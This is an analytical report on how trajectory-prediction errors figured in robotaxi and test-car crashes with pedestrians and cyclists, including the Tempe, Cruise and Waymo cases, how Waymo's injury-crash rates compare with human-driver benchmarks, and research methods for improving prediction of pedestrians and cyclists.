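Investigators established that the car's software wrongly predicted Elaine Herzberg's path before the crash that killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software also misclassified her and delayed braking, and the car's human operator was looking away from the road. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, engineers hired by the company listed the car's failure to anticipate her movement as a contributing factor. The official documents on two Waymo collisions, with a cyclist in 2024 and a child in 2026, do not establish whether the cars' predictions were wrong.

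### How could an investigator show that prediction was to blame?

Before a self-driving car hits someone, its sensors may fail to detect the person, its software may misclassify them or predict the wrong path, or its planner may respond badly to a good prediction. In a test car, the human operator may also fail to step in. An early failure often causes the later ones.

To attribute a crash to prediction, an investigator would need to show that the forecast was wrong while the car still had time to react, and that a correct forecast, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. That requires the car's internal records of its labels, forecasts and plans, because video alone can't show why a car braked late.

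Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described a prediction error that led to a crash, though with a bus rather than a pedestrian or cyclist. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The car had detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the front section would keep moving and the rear section would follow, but the bus was slowing down, so the car braked too late. Cruise traced the error to a software release from January and updated all its cars two days after the crash.

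Cruise issued another recall in August 2024, covering 1,194 robotaxis, for unexpected braking. The fix improved perception, prediction and planning, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, counted four injuries in the hard-braking crashes. Because the fix covered all three functions, we can't tell from it how many of the crashes began with a wrong prediction.

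### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. The car, a modified Volvo SUV with an operator at the wheel, had approached at about 72 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

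| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
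| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It forecast an object's path from the object's recent movement and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was to travel along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

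Whenever the software changed her class, it stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object with no known movement, even though she had been walking across the road. If the new class was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted a moment longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, at right angles to her actual path.

A much simpler forecast that used Herzberg's whole track and assumed she would keep moving at her current velocity would probably have put her in front of the car. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would cover 5.5 m in that time, enough to cross a typical 3.7 m lane and be well into the next one.

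The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from someone's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. This was a design problem rather than a shortage of data, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks.

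A rough calculation shows how early a correct forecast would have had to come. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², and braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. From 19.9 m/s (72 km/h), the stopping distance was about

$$\underbrace{19.9\times 1.4-\frac{5\times 1.4^3}{6}}_{\text{while braking builds up}}+\underbrace{\frac{(19.9-4.9)^2}{2\times 7}}_{\text{at full force}}\approx 25.6+16.1\approx 42\text{ m}$$

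The car covered that distance in 2.1 seconds. Ignoring other delays, a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough for the car to stop. At that moment, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The wrong forecasts therefore probably kept the car from stopping in time, but they occurred largely because the software kept changing how it classified her.

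The car's emergency response was also poor. Uber worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, so it programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

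The car hit her at 63 km/h. If it had started braking one second earlier, but with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been roughly 56 km/h. Even with the late forecast, braking with all the available grip after a 0.3-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 31 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, for an average adult and a vehicle of average height, the drop from 63 to 31 km/h lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 80% to 18%.

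The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking about two seconds before impact. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In its findings, the NTSB described the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path as a risk that Uber had not managed adequately.

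After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. When the company simulated the crash with a new version, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the new version also classified Herzberg correctly, so the simulation does not show whether better prediction alone would have saved her.

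Volvo simulated the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the results suggest that a separate safety system might have prevented her death without any change to Uber's predictions.

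### San Francisco, October 2023

Most of what is public about the Cruise crash comes from investigations that the company paid for. Cruise (2024) filed two reports with a California regulator, with many passages blacked out. One is a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of Cruise's dealings with officials, and the other is a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

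On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time, and the car sped up from 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in it. Koopman criticises the acceleration because California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and because the woman might have run back if she had seen the Nissan coming. His criticism is of the car's plan, which left little room for the prediction to be wrong.

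Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the Cruise car's forecasts for her and the Nissan implied that they might collide. According to Exponent's analysis, the software considered whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether the Nissan would hit her. Joint prediction might have helped, but the planner would still have had to slow the car in response.

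The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and carried her for over a second before she landed in the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise software tracked and classified her only intermittently after the first impact. It braked because it detected something in the way, but only a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 30 km/h.

Exponent could not assign a single root cause. It listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

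That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Judging from its speed, the Cruise car was then about 23 m from the point of impact, travelling at 7.9 m/s. Allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, the braking needed to stop in time was

$$a=\frac{7.9^2}{2\,(23-7.9\times 0.3)}\approx 1.5\text{ m/s}^2$$

This is gentle braking. Exponent calculated that even a brake request 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. The car only needed to slow down in response to the crash a few metres away. It did not need to forecast where she would land, which no prediction model could do reliably.

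After stopping briefly, the car moved forward with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent traced this to software that mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, and to a mapping error that made the car keep searching for a place to stop. Neither error involves predicting her path. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* after the crash also names the collision detection subsystem as the faulty component.

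Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians (NHTSA, 2025). Five involved collisions, and three of those caused injuries. The car took avoiding action in all five, but that does not show that it acted early enough or predicted correctly. NHTSA closed the investigation after the recall, when Cruise had already stopped operating, and made no finding about prediction.

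### When another vehicle hides a cyclist or a child

On 6 February 2024, a Waymo car hit a cyclist in San Francisco. According to the company's account, reprinted in Wessling (2024), *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*, the car had stopped at a four-way junction and let an oncoming truck through. It then moved off, but the truck had hidden the cyclist, who was following close behind. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxi collides with bicyclist in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighborhood* reported minor injuries and said that police were still investigating the cause.

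Prediction could matter only once the car had detected the cyclist. The crash report to NHTSA (2024) lists the car's speed as 18 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 3.5 m to stop from that speed. If the cyclist came into view when the car had less room than that, even a perfect forecast would have come too late for the car to stop. A wrong forecast could have contributed to the crash if the cyclist was visible earlier. The planner might also have avoided the crash by waiting until the area behind the truck was visible.

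Public databases can make such a crash look better understood than it is. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Collides with Cyclist in San Francisco, Prompting Regulatory Review* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists detection, prediction and "goal-driven organisation" as tasks that the AI system performs. The list is not evidence that the system failed at any of them.

The collision with a child in Santa Monica raises similar questions. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of the last of five vehicles queuing near her school. She went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 27 km/h braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. All aspects of the crash were still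 under investigation when the NTSB released this account in March.

According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo says its car slowed to under 10 km/h before hitting the child, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. The NTSB account confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives no impact speed.

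If Waymo's figures are right, a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Slowing from 27 to 10 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 4.2 m. If the car had been going 24 km/h and had reacted at the same point, with the same 0.3-second delay, it would have stopped about 70 cm before the point of impact. That speed, 15 mph, was the limit in a school zone that ended about 12 m before the crash site. The car was well under the limit at the crash site, which was 25 mph (40 km/h).

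NHTSA noted that it was normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A planner could slow the car in such a place without predicting any particular child's path. Prediction could have played a part if the car's sensors detected the girl before she went between the vehicles. The car's records should show whether they did, and what path the software predicted for her.

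### What do US crash reports leave out?

A 2021 federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. The reports help identify crashes, but their short descriptions of what each road user did rarely show why the car acted as it did. The published report on the 2024 cyclist collision has the street names blacked out. It was also revised after it was first submitted, and the changes included the car's listed speed.

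Early crash reports can omit crucial facts. Koopman notes that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports on the October 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, the failure that led to the recall. The company included the dragging in its thirty-day report.

Some reported collisions involve no obvious error by the car. In a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Waymo (2024) describes a car that stopped at a garage exit in San Francisco to let a cyclist pass. The cyclist slowed in front of the car, touched it, then dropped the bicycle and fell. Waymo calls this an "alleged collision". In a July 2026 report from Miami Beach, another car struck a cyclist, whose bicycle then hit a stationary Waymo. Both could be counted as collisions between a Waymo and a cyclist, but neither is evidence of how well Waymo predicts cyclists.

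Crash reports also leave out bad forecasts that did not lead to a crash. The investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians began partly because of two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Few of the 1,113 pedestrian conflicts ended in a collision, but some of the others may have involved bad forecasts too, with the pedestrian avoiding a collision by stopping or stepping back.

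A crash report would be more useful if it included a table like the one for Tempe, with the car's detections, classifications, forecasts and plans in the last few seconds before the crash. Investigators could then test whether a correct forecast would have changed the outcome. A reliable count of crashes is important for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, but without those records investigators can learn little from it about what caused the crashes.

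### How many of these crashes were prediction failures?

| Crash | Detection | Classification | Prediction | Planning and braking | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, 2018 | Detected 5.6 s before impact | Wrong throughout | Wrong until 1.2 s before impact | Held back braking | Operator distracted, the probable cause |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Intermittent after the Nissan hit her | Intermittent after the Nissan hit her | Did not anticipate her entering the lane, a contributing factor | Braked late, then dragged her | No operator in the car |
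| San Francisco, February 2024 | A truck hid the cyclist | Not established | Not established | Not established | No operator in the car |
| Santa Monica, January 2026 | Under investigation | Under investigation | Under investigation | Under investigation | No operator in the car |

Among these pedestrian and cyclist crashes, only Tempe can firmly be counted as one in which prediction failed, and other failures contributed to it. The Cruise crash is a weaker case because the evidence comes from a company-commissioned report, and "lack of anticipation" could mean either that the planner failed to slow down or that a forecast was missing. The articulated bus crash shows that a wrong forecast can directly cause a crash, but nobody has published such a clear finding for any of these four pedestrians and cyclists.

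None of the four crashes shows that having too few pedestrians or cyclists in the training data caused an injury. In Tempe, the main problems were the rules for assigning goals and discarding tracking history. Cruise's learned prediction model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane, and what happened next would be extremely rare in any dataset. These crashes are still weak evidence that underweighting pedestrians and cyclists is harmless, because there are only four of them and the forecasts behind the two Waymo collisions are not public.

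## Are pedestrians and cyclists safer around driverless cars than around human drivers?

Pedestrians and cyclists are probably safer around Waymo's driverless cars than around the average human driver in the same US cities. In 271.3 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist. Human drivers would have been in about 93 and 65 such crashes over the same distance. The result for cyclists is less certain because it depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. Most other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate such rates, and US crash-reporting rules do not cover prediction errors for any class of road user.

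### Waymo's crash counts

Waymo's Safety Impact data hub compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets. The figures through June 2026 cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
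| All types | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The totals in the first row follow from Waymo's rates per mile. The intervals follow from the counts, assuming the expected numbers are exact.

Chance alone could have made the count of nine crashes five or fourteen. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 4.1 cyclist crashes, nine or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 17.1, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. The 95% interval is therefore 4.1 to 17.1 crashes, or 6% to 26% of the human figure. For all injury crashes together, the interval is narrower, at 15% to 21%. The relative uncertainty in a count of $N$ crashes is about $\pm 1.96/\sqrt N$, which is 65% for nine crashes and 15% for 182.

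An earlier paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

### How is the human benchmark built?

Nobody can observe how many cyclists human drivers would have injured on Waymo's trips, so researchers have to estimate it. In simplified form, Waymo's estimate is

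$$\text{expected crashes}=\frac{1}{1-u}\sum_g m_g\,\frac{C_g}{V_g}$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of miles Waymo drove in area $g$, $C_g$ is the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported injury crashes there, $V_g$ is the number of miles people drove there, and $u$ is the share of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The human data cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

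Weighting the human benchmark by area can change the comparison a lot. Suppose human drivers injure 0.4 cyclists per million miles downtown and 0.05 in the suburbs. If 80% of a robotaxi's miles are downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.33. If only 20% of human miles are downtown, the citywide human average is 0.12. Compared with that average, a robotaxi that drove exactly like a human would look almost three times as dangerous.

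Waymo sets $u$ at 0.32, a national estimate from NHTSA, which raises the expected number of injury crashes by 47%. The true share may differ between cities, and perhaps between cyclists and car occupants. Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, without making this correction, so the overall result does not depend on the correction. That check is of little use for pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting one probably rarely sets off an airbag.

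Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, so it leaves out a cyclist who swerves to avoid the car and falls. It also leaves out crashes with a properly parked Waymo, which may exclude some cyclists hit by an opening door. Police data also omit vehicles that made no contact and do not count parked cars as vehicles in the crash. The comparison may still be fair, but both totals probably understate the harm to cyclists.

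### What did an independent study find?

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA and excluded crashes they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. This removed most of the incidents, including 33 of the 39 that involved a pedestrian and any company's automated car.

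They then compared the remaining Waymo crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The results by class were much less certain:

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
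| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 203 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The ratio of 1.19 for cyclists is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are more dangerous to them, because it is compatible with anything from a rate 62% below the human one to a rate almost four times as high. The study was too small to show a significant reduction for cyclists, even if Waymo's cars had no crashes with them. With 2.5 crashes expected, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 8% of the time.

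Across all companies, including test cars with a human on board, Teoh and colleagues found five cyclist crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them. They judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in three of the five, compared with 23 of the 159 crashes of all types. Five crashes are far too few to establish a pattern.

### How much depends on the benchmark?

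The two studies' estimated crash rates differ more for human drivers than for Waymo. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found only 0.05 police-reported crashes with cyclists per million miles.

Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference between Waymo's benchmarks and Teoh and colleagues' injury rates for human drivers. Much of the rest seems to come from San Francisco. If Teoh and colleagues' rates are raised by 47% to allow for unreported crashes, they come within about 2% of Waymo's benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the adjusted rate. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's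 miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

Waymo's weighting is the better choice in principle, because crash rates per mile are usually higher in dense neighbourhoods. The table shows how much the results for pedestrians and cyclists depend on it, keeping Waymo's 7 pedestrian and 9 cyclist crashes and changing only the human crash rate.

| Human rate | Pedestrian crashes expected | Reduction (95% interval) | Cyclist crashes expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
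| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's benchmark | 93 | 93% (84–97%) | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Waymo's, without unreported crashes | 63 | 89% (77–96%) | 44 | 80% (61–91%) |
| Teoh and colleagues', with unreported crashes | 34 | 79% (57–92%) | 20 | 55% (15–80%) |
| Teoh and colleagues', as published | 23 | 69% (37–88%) | 14 | 34% (from a 25% increase to a 70% reduction) |

Waymo's cars do clearly better than human drivers around pedestrians in every row, but it is unclear from the last row whether they do better around cyclists. That row is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries that Waymo had to report but leaves out human crashes that nobody reported. It also treats central San Francisco like the average of its region. The third row is a more reasonable worst case, and its reduction for cyclists is still significant but could be as small as 15%.

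None of these benchmarks adjusts for the time of day. About 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If robotaxis do more of their driving in the evening, when fewer people cycle, they would hit fewer cyclists per mile without being any better at avoiding them. Waymo says it cannot correct for this because the available mileage data are annual averages. For crashes in general, the missing correction may make Waymo look worse, because human crash rates are usually higher late at night.

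A better measure for cyclists would be crashes per cyclist encountered. Waymo's cars could count the cyclists they pass, but there is no matching count for human drivers.

### How can crashes be rare if forecasts for cyclists are poor?

A model can often mispredict cyclists while the car that uses it seldom hits one. The two rates are connected roughly by

$$\text{crashes}\approx\text{encounters}\times P(\text{miss})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{miss})$$

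If Waymo's cars had to forecast a cyclist's path once every ten miles, they would make about 27 million forecasts in 271.3 million miles. At the 17% miss rate of the research model ModeSeq on Waymo's benchmark, about 4.6 million of those forecasts would be misses. Even if all nine injury crashes began with a miss, only about one miss in 500,000 would have led to an injury. The rest would have been harmless, mostly because the cyclist was far from the car's path or the planner left enough room. Waymo's onboard software may also have a far lower miss rate than ModeSeq.

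Human drivers sometimes drink, speed or look at their phones. A driverless car could be worse than an attentive person at predicting where a cyclist will go and still hit fewer cyclists than the average driver, because it monitors the road constantly and keeps to the speed limit.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars err on the side of caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious. In one case, the Waymo had stopped on a freeway. Such caution can protect cyclists but surprise a driver behind. Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes is 48%, the smallest reduction among the crash types it lists.

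Waymo's reduction is a little smaller for cyclists than for pedestrians, as expected if cyclists were harder to predict, but the difference could easily be chance. If the true reductions were equal, the 16 crashes would split on average into 9.4 with pedestrians and 6.6 with cyclists. A split at least as unlikely as the actual 7 and 9 would happen about 31% of the time.

### Objections to the comparison

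Waymo chose the methods and did the analysis, which is a good reason for caution. Its crash counts come from legally required reports, and it publishes the data behind its results, so others can check the calculations. The mileage is harder to check, and even Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figures. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), says Waymo's methods were designed with close attention to making the comparison fair. She, Teoh and Kidd have worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies, so they are not complete outsiders.

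Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Waymo also took part in that study, and the published totals do not separate cyclists from car passengers.

Some of the apparent benefit comes from driverless cars travelling with no one on board. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes of all US operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause an injury. This matters less for pedestrians and cyclists, because the person most likely to be hurt is outside the car whether or not it has passengers.

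The average human driver may also be the wrong standard. Fitzgerald (2026) calls it far too low and argues that investment in public transport would save more lives. Teoh and colleagues accept that a car is not "safe" just because it beats the average, which includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver, but it says a crash rate for such drivers is hard to estimate because nobody records how many miles they drive. The existing comparison can show that replacing average drivers reduces injuries, but not that the cars handle cyclists as well as a careful driver would.

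If robotaxis add traffic, some of the safety benefit could disappear. But based on Waymo's benchmark, its cars would have to drive about seven miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel out the reduction in injury crashes with cyclists.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and only some of those would have involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo reports about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence that road users as a group are safer around Waymo's cars, but the published breakdown by crash type does not cover crashes this severe.

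The results may not hold in other places. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Using human crashes from the same areas keeps the comparison fair within them. But none of Waymo's five areas has anything like the mix of road users in central Delft, and Waymo's forecasts might be worse there. Human drivers in Delft may also be better at avoiding cyclists, which would change the benchmark.

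### What do other companies have to disclose?

US companies have to report crashes but not mileage. NHTSA's 2021 order covers crashes involving vulnerable road users, including very minor ones. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. For the other operators, researchers can count crashes but cannot calculate how often they happen per mile.

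Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that someone might have reported to the police, of which two involved a pedestrian, one a cyclist and one a motorcyclist. Waymo had 64, of which one involved a pedestrian, three a cyclist and one a motorcyclist. Without comparable mileage, these counts do not show which company's cars were safer for cyclists. Zoox had only ten such crashes in total, including those with a human on board. Comparable crash rates by type of road user do not seem to exist for Tesla or Baidu either.

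Crash rates have differed widely between driverless car companies, so Waymo's record doesn't show how safe its competitors are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares companies in San Francisco using early mileage reports from California. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it began commercial service. These figures include very minor crashes and cover less than two million driverless miles in total, but a fourfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

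Researchers who lack mileage data can compare the mix of crash types instead, as Jang does. Two differences from human drivers appeared in every version of the analysis: driverless cars had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Neither difference involves pedestrians or cyclists. The method also cannot show whether cyclists are safer, since their share of crashes can rise just because other crashes have become rarer.

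The federal order does not require companies to report how often their software misclassifies or mispredicts cyclists, and no other US rule seems to require error rates by road-user class. Requirements in the EU, the UK and China may differ. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was driving or supervising. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for each road-user class and company, but not how well the cars predict what cyclists will do. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Monitoring is even harder for cyclists, because Waymo's 271 million miles produced only nine injury crashes involving them.

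## What reduces the errors for pedestrians and cyclists?

Researchers in Delft cut the average prediction error by 22% for pedestrians and 20% for cyclists. They gave each class its own network and map, and added automatically labelled training data. Vehicle forecasts improved too. Most other remedies have had smaller effects, and some have improved forecasts for hard cases while making ordinary ones worse. Training larger models on more data also improves driving in simulation, but the published results do not show whether pedestrians and cyclists benefit. The other remedies in this section have only been shown to improve prediction scores.

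### A separate network and map for each class

Boekema and colleagues (2025) started from PGP, the model that picks routes through a lane graph made for cars. They gave each class its own encoder and decoder, so training on vehicles no longer changes the weights that predict cyclists.

They also gave each class its own graph. The vehicle graph contains only legal moves. The cyclist graph adds a reversed copy of every lane segment, which lets the model choose a route against traffic. The pedestrian graph adds a star centred on the person, with eight arms for walking in different directions and a central point for standing still. The star lines up with the nearest lane, since most pedestrians in the data walk along the road or across it. It also connects to any lane within 2 m, so the model can account for approaching traffic.

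The extra training data came from the recording car's lidar. Human annotators had labelled road users only within the front camera's 60° view. Boekema and colleagues trained a detector on those labels, ran it on the lidar scans all around the car, and linked its detections into tracks. They then trained the prediction model on these automatic tracks first and on the human-labelled ones afterwards.

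The table shows how much minADE fell when the full set of changes was applied to PGP and to a version of TNT, a model that first picks likely end points and then draws paths to them.

| Model | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles up to 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGP | 22.2% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| TNT | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.6% |

If PGP's original errors were close to the 0.27 m and 0.53 m that Prutsch and Possegger report, these cuts amount to about 6 cm for pedestrians and 11 cm for cyclists. PGP's miss rate fell by 13 percentage points for pedestrians but only 6 for cyclists, so it probably still misses most of the cyclists it missed before.

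For pedestrians, most of PGP's improvement came from the design. Without the extra data, the new networks and graphs cut the error by 14.8%, and pre-training then removed another 8.7% of what was left:

$$1-(1-0.148)(1-0.087)\approx 0.222$$

With TNT, prediction errors for pedestrians fell by 12.1% both with and without pre-training. The extra data therefore seems to have added little to the new design in that case, although it helped the original TNT.

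It is less clear which part of the design matters. The version with separate encoders, decoders and graphs was best for every class, but versions with only some of these changes gave mixed results. The parts may work well only together. Chance could also explain some of the variation, because the test set has only about 85 cyclists.

The class-specific models need more memory and computing time, but Boekema and colleagues found them fast enough for real-time use on an older graphics card. A more serious drawback is that a wrong class label selects the wrong network as well as the wrong map. Separate networks might also work less well on Argoverse 2, where the cyclist network would have to learn from about 1% of the data. The study did not connect any of the models to a planner.

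### Would a class label be enough?

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to keep one shared network and give it the class as an input. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* tested this with four kinds of neural network and also tested a simpler method based on a motion map, which records people's usual speed and direction at each location.

The motion-map method starts from a road user's current velocity and adjusts it at each step towards a velocity drawn from the map. If the current speed is $\rho_{t-1}$ and the map suggests $\rho_s$, the next speed is

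$$\rho_t=\rho_{t-1}+(\rho_s-\rho_{t-1})\,e^{-\beta(\rho_s-\rho_{t-1})^2}$$

with $\beta=5$. Suppose someone is walking at 1.2 m/s. If the map suggests 0.9 m/s, the forecast slows to about 1.0 m/s. If the map suggests 0.2 m/s, the exponential term is close to zero and the forecast stays at about 1.2 m/s. The method therefore ignores the map when someone moves very differently from the usual pattern. The class-specific version builds one map for each class.

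These are the average errors on the Stanford campus recordings, in pixels, when each method makes a single forecast:

| Method | Cyclists, no label | Cyclists, with label | Pedestrians, no label | Pedestrians, with label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM network | 64.1 | 64.4 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| Transformer | 65.3 | 64.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| GAN (generative network) | 67.3 | 67.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
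| VAE (generative network) | 68.2 | 67.8 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Motion map | 64.4 | 63.6 | 19.9 | 19.7 |

The class label changed the cyclist error by at most 2%, less than the variation between repeated runs. Labels helped more in a laboratory dataset where people carried boxes or walked in groups, reducing the transformer's error from 0.72 m to 0.67 m. One reason could be that a cyclist can already be identified by speed, while a person's task in a laboratory is harder to infer from a short track.

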